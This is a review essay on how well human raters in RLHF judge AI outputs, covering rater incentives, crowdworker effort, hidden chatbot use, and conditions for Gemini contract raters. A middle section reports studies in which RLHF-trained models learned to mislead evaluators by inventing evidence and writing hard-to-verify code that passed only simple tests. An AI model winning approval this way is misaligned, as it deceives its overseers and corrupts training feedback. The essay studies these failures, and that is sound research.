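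In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one far from the edge. The cliff road is better for a car that never slips. A rater who thinks the car never slips will prefer the clip of the cliff road. If the rater is wrong, a car trained on this preference may drive over the edge.

They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace each clip's reward with αS. S is the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than what the AI would typically do at that point. The rater judges these advantages by assuming that the AI will afterwards behave as they expect. α measures how consistently the rater's choices follow these sums. Two raters who see the same clips and want the same things can therefore disagree because one trusts the AI more.

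Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained AI's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, this limit is ten times δ. The proof covers small, idealized problems in which raters never choose inconsistently, so we can infer little from it about how large the loss would be in practice.

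In simulations with a small grid world, results were usually best when raters knew how often the AI moved at random. When it never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who thought half of its moves were random. But when 10% of the moves were random, raters who thought none were did better than raters who knew the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

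The team then tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences. They had 259 people compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Every video showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and riskier. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed reliably from people who had watched nothing.

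Watching a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving, whatever they think of this car. The researchers tried to rule this out by asking participants which skills the car needed to learn, and those who had seen the crash wrote less favorable comments. That supports the theory, but it doesn't show that participants' preferences changed because they thought less of the car.

The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, because Dandekar and colleagues believe that low confidence on platforms like Prolific often reflects disengagement or rushing instead of real uncertainty. They may be right, but they didn't test this. Along with people who weren't trying, the filter removes diligent people who couldn't decide, and they matter most for the competence gap.

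Beliefs about a chatbot may work similarly. A rater who thinks the model rarely makes mistakes has less reason to prefer the more cautious of two answers, because they expect the bolder one to be right and more useful. Trust in the model could then affect pairwise choices even when both answers come from the same model. The driving experiment makes this plausible, but its participants did not judge text.

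### Paying people to catch a persuasive model

Neither the crowdworkers who marked errors nor the people who watched the driving videos earned more for a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid participants for accuracy and measured their effort. They asked whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the code. The researchers knew the correct answer in both tasks, and evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

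Thirty-five people from the freelancing platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the passages. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, for up to $9 each.

The researchers trained the passage model with two reward models. One had learned from judgments on the same kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This check roughly imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

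| Task and training reward | Wrong judgments before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

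Wen and colleagues checked whether reduced effort was an explanation, and the evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard on outputs produced after RLHF. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages from both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones.

The evaluators' comments suggest why this effort failed. After RLHF, the passage model was better at inventing evidence, picking quotations that seemed to support its answer and sticking to one line of argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. Simple tests can't reveal faults that appear only with complicated inputs. Similarly, in the experiment by Beck and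 colleagues, finding the right cell in a table didn't reveal the rule errors that participants missed.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to search for relevant lines and rely on the model's argument for the rest. Most of them could presumably have answered the questions with enough time, as untimed readers did when the answer key was made. The deadline created much of the difficulty, so the result applies most directly to raters who could judge an output but lack the time.

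The payments for judging programs gave evaluators good reason to hide their uncertainty. A judgment made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one made with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A company that pays only for correct labels gives its raters a similar incentive to guess.

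This experiment can't show how often ordinary raters stop trying, because the researchers screened out the people most likely to do so before it began. They hired 45 people for the passages and dropped 10 after a practice round, mainly for low accuracy and particularly for blindly agreeing with the model. They hired 20 people for the programs and dropped 10 who were very careless or seemed to have submitted ChatGPT's evaluations as their own. The paper doesn't report how many people were dropped for each reason, but deference, carelessness and hidden use of AI all appeared in practice rounds of only ten items.

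The evaluators also didn't know which outputs came from the model after RLHF, so they couldn't decide in advance to put less effort into those. They would have had to notice while judging an item that it was too hard for them. A persuasive wrong answer may seem easy to judge, so the rater has little reason to give up.

### Flaws in the training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its results as a natural consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after examining the code.

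Chandna and colleagues found that the training software had cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored the model's answer and argument without access to any of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In these conditions, a model can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original training again, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

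They then corrected these flaws in one of the three settings, the passages with the general reward model. They also used a newer language model that could take the full text as input, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains why the original model learned to win rewards without becoming more accurate, but one of their own tests complicates this. When they put the flaws back and kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. Restoring the full text clearly helped the model learn to answer correctly, though using a newer model and adding the reasoning step had already removed that pattern.

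They didn't retrain the programming model, so the rise in error from 31.3% to 45.7% hasn't been tested in the same way. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a low limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

The original team replied that the limits were part of the design, because people with little time can't read a long source to check each answer, and a reward model without the source is in a similar position. The team also said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face the problem. These are fair reasons to study such conditions, but the original paper doesn't mention the limits, and a reader would reasonably assume that the models had seen enough text to answer.

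Chandna and colleagues criticize how the models came to produce misleading outputs, but they did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in that study saw the outputs alongside the passage, were rewarded for correct judgments, and approved many more of the wrong outputs with no measured drop in effort. The human data are therefore still good evidence that motivated people can miss persuasive errors under time pressure, but much weaker evidence that a well-run RLHF process would produce such errors.

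A smaller test by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. They also trained models with a reward for true correctness and showed evaluators the outputs for 160 questions. These models misled people far less often. The passage model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". So people did admit that they couldn't judge some outputs, at least when they saw no persuasive argument.

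### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether raters try less hard as outputs move further beyond their competence. Researchers would have to vary how far the outputs exceed raters' competence and record effort while people label preferences. No such experiment seems to have appeared in preprints, where most RLHF researchers publish, though several come close.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, sorted 266 misconceptions into eight difficulty levels and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably at the harder levels. The paper reports no measure of effort, so we can't tell whether people struggled with the hardest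 pairs or gave up on them. The difficulty levels came from an AI model's estimates of how likely each misconception was to be true, which may not match what people find hard.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured effort but didn't vary the competence gap. They asked 300 people on Prolific to compare pairs of chatbot responses to everyday requests, such as ideas for flavoring beef patties. The text was blurred except where the participant pointed the mouse, so the researchers could record what each person read. Participants went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. They tended to skip the later parts of responses.

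Raters who took longer to read agreed less often with other raters, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty. If they are right, people slowed down on pairs they found difficult. But the researchers had excluded the longest texts, and few people need special knowledge to judge ideas for a burger.

Other timing data also suggest that uncertain raters keep working. In *IKIWISI* (2025), participants who judged the reliability of image-recognition models took longer when a model's performance was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters took slightly longer to answer "I don't know" about the content of an answer than to give it the middle score. Raters who chose "I don't know" to avoid effort would presumably have done so quickly. The same raters gave high scores faster than low ones, which could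 reflect deference, but good answers may also require less thought.

The clearest sign that raters reduce their effort comes from *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), in which annotators compared answers to coding questions on seven dimensions while imagining themselves as a particular kind of user. They called the work difficult and exhausting, and several said that they sometimes skimmed especially long responses and used rules of thumb to choose. The study was small, and it can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, so the annotators may have skimmed responses that they were able to understand.

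These results may be more consistent than they seem. If raters make an effort only when it improves accuracy enough to be worthwhile, they should work longer as outputs get harder, because checking takes more time. Past some point, checking no longer helps enough and effort should drop sharply. Experiments with moderately hard outputs would then find only the rise. To find the drop, if there is one, a study would have to include outputs well beyond the raters' competence.

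GPQA suggests a way to test whether raters' effort depends on their competence. Researchers could hire chemists, physicists and biologists and have each compare right and wrong answers from all three subjects, matched for length and tone. Each rater would then have a small competence gap on some pairs and a large one on others. If effort does depend on competence, raters should read and search the web less outside their own subject. A larger bonus on half the pairs would help separate tedium from inability. The researchers would also have to keep careless and deferential raters in the sample, because they are the most likely to stop trying.

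## Crowdwork studies: pay, checks and the hidden use of AI

Careless workers are common on crowdwork platforms, where people do short online tasks for small payments. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a requester posts a task at a fixed price, workers choose which tasks to do, and the requester approves or rejects each submission. If a submission is rejected, the worker earns nothing for it and their approval rate falls. The lower rate can cost the worker far more than the task paid, because requesters often accept only workers with a rate of 98% or more.

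Fixed pay per task rewards speed. A worker who takes five minutes over a 50-cent task earns $6 an hour, and one who takes half as long earns $12. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, point out that workers on fixed pay do best to satisfice, handing in work of minimally acceptable quality and starting the next task.

Satisficing leaves traces in the data. Some workers finish before they could have read the question. Others choose the same option for every item, or the left-hand answer in every pair. Many requesters also add attention checks that anyone who reads the question should pass, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on the third line.

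Even workers with excellent records fail such checks. Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, asked 564 of MTurk's top-rated workers to read about a technology product and fill in a survey. Of these, 126 (22.3%) failed at least one of three checks, which tested logic, honesty and time spent. They failed 152 checks in total, so at least 100 people failed only one. The honesty check caught the most people but still missed a quarter of the 126. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, finds that removing bogus respondents generally improves a poll but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

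A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. Little of this can be due to a competence gap, since most of these tasks require only reading. Researchers who find careless labels on difficult outputs therefore need to know how careless the same workers are on easy ones.

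### What a bonus can buy

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested when performance-based pay improves the quality of work. In their first experiment, 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article for 50 cents. The researchers had inserted 20 typos, so they could count exactly how many each worker found. Some workers were offered another $1 if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those workers found about 1.3 more typos on average than workers who weren't offered a bonus.

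Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally improved just as much. Ho and colleagues think the reason is fear of rejection. Workers didn't know how many typos they had to find to get paid, so they had more reason to be thorough when more money was at stake. To test this, the researchers told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their pay. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers who had no guarantee.

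Ho and colleagues express this as a formula for what a worker expects to gain from work of quality q:

$$U(q)=p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q)$$

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a proofreader thinks a second reading would raise the chance of approval from 80% to 90% and the chance of the bonus from 30% to 50%. With a base of 50 cents and a bonus of $1, the second reading raises expected pay by 25 cents, 5 from the base and 20 from the bonus. Without the bonus, the gain is 5 cents, and if approval is also guaranteed, there is no gain. A worker who believes that a second reading wouldn't reveal anything new also expects no gain from it.

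Bonuses didn't help on every task. The researchers compared four, and measured whether workers who took longer did better.

| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Did a bonus improve quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | Yes |
| Deciding whether two images are identical | Yes, by 0.17 right answers per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear effect (accuracy was already 95%) |
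| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No (accuracy stayed near 75%) |

Ho and colleagues call the first two tasks effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces better work. The bonus for the other two, handwriting and speech, depended on gold questions. There was little room for improvement on the handwriting task and plenty on the speech task, but people doing the speech task seem to have been at the limit of what they could hear.

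The speech task is therefore the closest of the four to rating an output that is too hard to judge. But the paper doesn't compare how long people spent with and without the bonus, so the transcribers may have replayed the clips and still failed, or decided that replaying them was pointless. The link between time and quality is also an imperfect test of whether effort helps, because people with a good ear for accents finish sooner and make fewer mistakes, which could hide a benefit of listening twice.

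Proofreaders who earned a bonus only if they found every typo that others had found did slightly worse than those who needed to find 75%, and they no longer did reliably better than workers without a bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that some gave up because the bonus seemed out of reach. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a rater who expects to fail a hard gold question may also give up.

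### Two experiments in which the size of the bonus hardly mattered

Earlier experiments had been less encouraging. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes for motivating people to analyze content, and most made little difference. Yin, Chen and Sun offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for clicking a button fast enough or for finding five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus affected neither the quality of the work nor the time people spent on the pictures.

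Ho and colleagues argue that both results fit their own. Shaw and colleagues offered a bonus of only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents. In the proofreading task, a bonus in the same proportion (5 cents on 50) also had little or no effect, but larger bonuses had an effect. The bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues was even smaller relative to base pay, averaging about 4%. In the experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun, the base payment was 1 cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times as large and may have already drawn out people's best effort. That experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses work.

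This explanation is plausible, although Ho and colleagues varied the size of the bonus on only one task. It also omits the most useful result from each of the older experiments. Two of the schemes that Shaw and colleagues tested improved the work, and both made a worker's pay depend on other workers' answers. Yin, Chen and Sun found that people responded when the bonus changed between two tasks. Relative to their own first result, people whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found 0.76 fewer differences on the second task than people whose bonus stayed at 32 cents. They also cut their time by about a minute more.

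Workers seem to judge a payment against what they have just earned, so a company that offers raters a generous bonus for one project and withdraws it for the next could get less effort than if it had never offered one.

None of these tasks involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The closest may be Harris's experiment, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which people judged the relevance of résumés. Paying for performance made them slower and more accurate. Whether it would do the same for preference rating presumably depends on whether the rater can judge the output.

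### Handing over the writing

Chatbots gave workers another way to save effort. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how many MTurk workers were using them about six months after ChatGPT's release. They offered workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 people.

To find the AI-written summaries, they trained a small language model as a classifier. Its human examples came from a study that predated ChatGPT, and its AI examples were ChatGPT's responses to the task's instructions. The classifier correctly classified about 99% of examples it hadn't seen. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a greater than 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 of the 46 (33%) a greater than 98% probability.

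The published range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of cutoff. The small number of summaries adds more uncertainty, and the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records provided a partial check on the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is only mildly reassuring, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one in five human summaries would still get all five right about a third of the time. The classifier also flagged as AI-written 10 of the 13 summaries in which workers had pasted text that barely overlapped with the abstract, which is better evidence.

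In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to 161 workers on Prolific a few weeks later. All three of their estimates put AI use at about a third. They then tested ways to prevent it on 720 more workers, using nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use an LLM and showed the abstract as an image, so that its text couldn't be copied. Asking workers to summarize the abstract "in your own words" had no reliable effect.

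Asking workers about AI use isn't a good way to measure it. Of 31 workers who left clear traces of using an LLM, only 11 admitted it.

The AI-written summaries kept about 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones. Workers who were directly asked not to use an LLM kept fewer key terms. But the AI-written summaries resembled each other more, and preference labels would presumably also lose independence if raters consulted the same chatbot.

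### A third of workers or one submission in a hundred

Later estimates of AI use by crowdworkers range from under 1% to over 80%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in mid-2025. They flagged participants for suspected AI use if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

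Preventive measures had mixed results. On Prolific, asking people to avoid AI reduced the share from 8% to zero, a difference of only four people. On MTurk, the researchers disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. These workers seem to have made no effort when they couldn't paste answers from a chatbot.

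*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The research team matched 712,930 submissions on a research platform with chat histories donated by workers who used ChatGPT weekly. About 68% of these workers had used AI on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and that rate hadn't detectably risen in more than three years. Just 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

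These figures are compatible with a third of workers using AI to write a summary. Veselovsky and colleagues chose their task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, while the 1% figure covers more than 127,000 studies of every kind. The 1% may also be too low, because people who rely heavily on AI may not want to donate their ChatGPT histories, which don't show the use of other chatbots.

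Researchers paid for nearly all the AI-assisted submissions, even when they had prohibited its use. The proofreaders worked harder when they feared rejection, but workers who use a chatbot have little reason to fear it.

AI agents, programs that can navigate websites on their own, might also complete whole surveys with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, found little sign of this. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon's team flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Even the flagged responses were mostly poor and inconsistent, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than modern chatbots.

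Prolific has an interest in this result because it sells access to human participants. It paid for the study, built the detector and employs two of the authors. Its chief executive, Bradley (2026), has cited the study in an open letter that questions whether the problem is as widespread as people fear. In a test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents can evade standard checks, objects that outsiders can't verify the company's claims without access to the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a separate preprint, reports large differences among seven platforms.

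Prolific's interest in the result is a reason for caution, but not for dismissing it. Gordon also co-wrote the study that found a third of Prolific workers using LLMs to write summaries, which reflected poorly on the company. A more important limitation is that the new study looked for agents and wasn't designed to count people who paste one question into a chatbot and then do the rest themselves.

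| Where and when | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 2023 | Summaries that looked AI-written | 33–46% |
| Prolific, 2023 | Summaries that looked AI-written | 33–35% |
| Prolific, 2025 | Survey participants with suspicious pasting or an admission | 8% |
| MTurk, 2025 | Survey participants with suspicious pasting or an admission | 84% |
| Research platform, over three years | Submissions matched to a ChatGPT conversation | 1% |
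| Twelve survey companies, 2026 | Responses that an AI agent seemed to have completed | under 1% |
| MTurk, 2026 | Responses that an AI agent seemed to have completed | about 16% |

Researchers who hire crowdworkers often can't tell how much those workers use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdwork, most commonly to evaluate AI models' outputs. Of the 100, 44 had noticed LLM use in their data, but that figure doesn't show how many workers were responsible. Researchers worried about the problem were also probably more likely to take the survey, and nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill it in.

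Those 44 researchers most often reported an AI-like style and unusually fast completion as warning signs. But speed is an unreliable sign. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 606 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, and 41 of the 46 suspected participants were on MTurk, so it may reflect the platform more than AI use. Either way, a rule that removes the fastest workers would have missed most of the suspected participants.

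### From writing a summary to clicking a preference

The figures for summaries may not apply to preference rating. Writing 100 words takes several minutes, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. But a rater who doesn't care which answer is better can click on one in a second or two, which is faster than copying the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and reading its verdict. A chatbot saves time only for raters who would otherwise read the answers properly, or who have to pass gold questions or write a reason for their choice.

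Xu and Malkin provide some evidence that people use chatbots selectively. Their survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph participants had just read. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others, so at least a third of the suspected users don't seem to have asked a chatbot about this question. Xu and Malkin think that some people may use AI for the written answers and click through the rest without paying attention.

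But people do sometimes use AI for questions they answer by clicking. In the donated histories, half of the AI-assisted submissions involved what Guntuku calls bounded responses, as opposed to open-ended text. The platform's LLM detector didn't cover bounded responses. They made up only half of 1% of submissions, but most studies on such a platform probably offered no bonus for a right answer, so workers had little reason to look one up. Workers have more reason to do so in rating work with frequent gold questions.

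Agents could remove the inconvenience of copying, because they can read a page and click on it directly. When Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026, Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Claude completed the basic version in 17 of 30 attempts but refused every time when the survey asked for people's own answers, while Perplexity still completed that version in 7 of 30. These refusals depended on the agent recognizing that the survey asked for personal opinions. Agents might be less likely to refuse a page that asks which of two programs is better, and they have improved a good deal since February.

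### Writing for an AI judge

Companies can also use AI to check the work people submit. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested how workers respond. In late 2024, 208 people on Prolific each wrote captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They earned $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30%. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a person would. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions from 0 to 9.

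| | Human judge expected | ChatGPT judge expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that people who expect an AI judge write more but write worse. It is clear enough that they write more, but whether they write worse depends on how one treats length. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who had expected it to judge them, while the students gave them slightly higher ones. Both kinds of grader preferred the work of people who expected a human judge only when the researchers compared captions of equal length. The students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters from people who expected ChatGPT to judge them should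 have been worth about 0.22 points, but their actual advantage was 0.10.

That adjustment is questionable, because expecting ChatGPT to judge their captions led people to write longer ones. If longer captions are better because they are more detailed, correcting for length removes a real improvement. It seems safer to say that people wrote more for the AI judge without a matching gain in quality.

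The extra pasting may matter more for rating. Pasted text was the researchers' main sign of outside help, and it was twice as common when people expected ChatGPT to judge them. It also explains the difference in speed, because the two groups took equally long once the researchers accounted for pasting. So there is little sign that people who wrote their own captions tried less hard when a machine was judging them. Participants did say they felt happier about a high score from a person (4.41 on a five-point scale, against 4.09), and Almog and colleagues suggest that this kind of reward may have motivated them.

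Raters have another reason to consult a chatbot when an AI checks their labels, because the chatbot's answer is a good guess at the checker's. The caption writers had less of this incentive, since it is harder to predict how ChatGPT will judge a caption than which of two answers it will choose.

### Is the chatbot faster or better?

Much of the evidence is consistent with workers using AI to save time. In the Prolific summarizing experiment, people who admitted using an LLM finished 21.9% sooner than the rest. In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, people spent nearly three times as long on captions without pasted text as on captions with it. Most of these tasks were also well within workers' ability. For example, almost anyone can describe a photograph of children holding skateboards.

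Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, of whom about a third said they had used LLMs to answer open-ended survey questions. Their most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, not speed. This suggests that they think the chatbot writes better than they do, but not necessarily that it knows more. People may also prefer to give a reason that doesn't sound lazy.

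These studies can't settle the question, because none of them varied how far a task exceeded the worker's ability. In the summarizing experiment, people who often used LLMs were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use one for the task, but they might have done so out of trust, for speed or out of habit.

At least one caption writer used ChatGPT to get information about a photograph. It showed a woman taking a picture of a cupcake under a white umbrella, and the participant asked what the umbrella was for. A company that treats every use of AI as cheating would count this participant as a cheater, along with those who pasted in all 20 captions.

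## What working raters and their employers report

In December 2024, Google told some of the raters who assess answers from its chatbot Gemini to stop skipping questions they weren't qualified to judge. The raters work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. They were previously supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance that TechCrunch saw, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field.

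Someone with no scientific background could therefore no longer skip a specialized cardiology question. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, contractors could skip a prompt only if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected internally that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better.

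Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters are asked to judge only what they understand.

### What happens to a partial rating

Google's defense is reasonable if raters score formatting and accuracy separately and the company discards accuracy scores that come with a note. It is much weaker if raters have to pick the better of two answers overall, as at least one GlobalLogic worker has described doing. A rater who can judge the layout of a cardiology answer but not its medical content will probably choose the answer with the better layout. Unless somebody reads the note, that choice looks like any other preference label. Google hasn't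 said publicly what it does with the notes.

The company may have had good reasons to restrict skipping. Raters can skip a prompt because it is long or dull, and they may misjudge what they can assess. But when a rater skips an item, the company at least knows that it has no usable judgment on it.

If the ratings only measure Gemini's performance, a bad rating won't enter a reward model. But it could still lead a company comparing two versions of a model to choose the one that formats its errors more attractively. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that one of GlobalLogic's first recruits also often rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Google's statement about ratings doesn't cover that work.

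The rule change would make a useful natural experiment because raters began judging prompts they would previously have skipped. GlobalLogic could compare the time raters spent on prompts with and without a note, and ask specialists to rate some of the same answers. Neither company seems to have published such a comparison, so we don't know how raters handled these prompts.

Raters were already judging unfamiliar subjects before the change. OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg investigation of Google contractors who assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

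### Fifteen minutes to check an answer

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a *Guardian* report by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who often have advanced degrees. One worker had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. Another began with 30 minutes per task, which the company cut to 15 after about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more.

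If a task contains two such responses, a rater needs about four minutes to read them and has eleven left to check them. At the pace of the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the rater could check four or five of perhaps 50 sentences in those eleven minutes.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in late 2024 and got less than a week of training, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity. Within days they were asking why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, which she knew little about. A super rater told Bansal that he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew nothing about either.

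Some contractors' timers give even hourly raters a reason to hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Google workers and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a rater at Telus, another of Google's contractors, who might get five minutes to review a three-hour video. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, about what Telus pays, taking twice the allotted time would cut the rater's effective wage to $7. A former worker on another platform, Outlier, described tasks that expired after a maximum time and then paid nothing. Raters who are about to run out of time on such a task have a strong incentive to guess.

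AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also contains the closest thing to a survey of how raters handle tasks beyond their ability. It surveyed 160 US data workers about their conditions between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them at greater length. Median pay was $15 an hour. Employers set an estimated time for each task for 69% of the workers, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week.

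The report's headline figure is that 87% of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". A more informative figure is that 46% said it happened several times a week or more. Neither figure measures whether respondents know enough to judge the outputs, because people can know a subject without being trained in a company's rating categories, or be trained in the categories without knowing the subject. The results also don't show what people do with a task they can neither judge nor skip.

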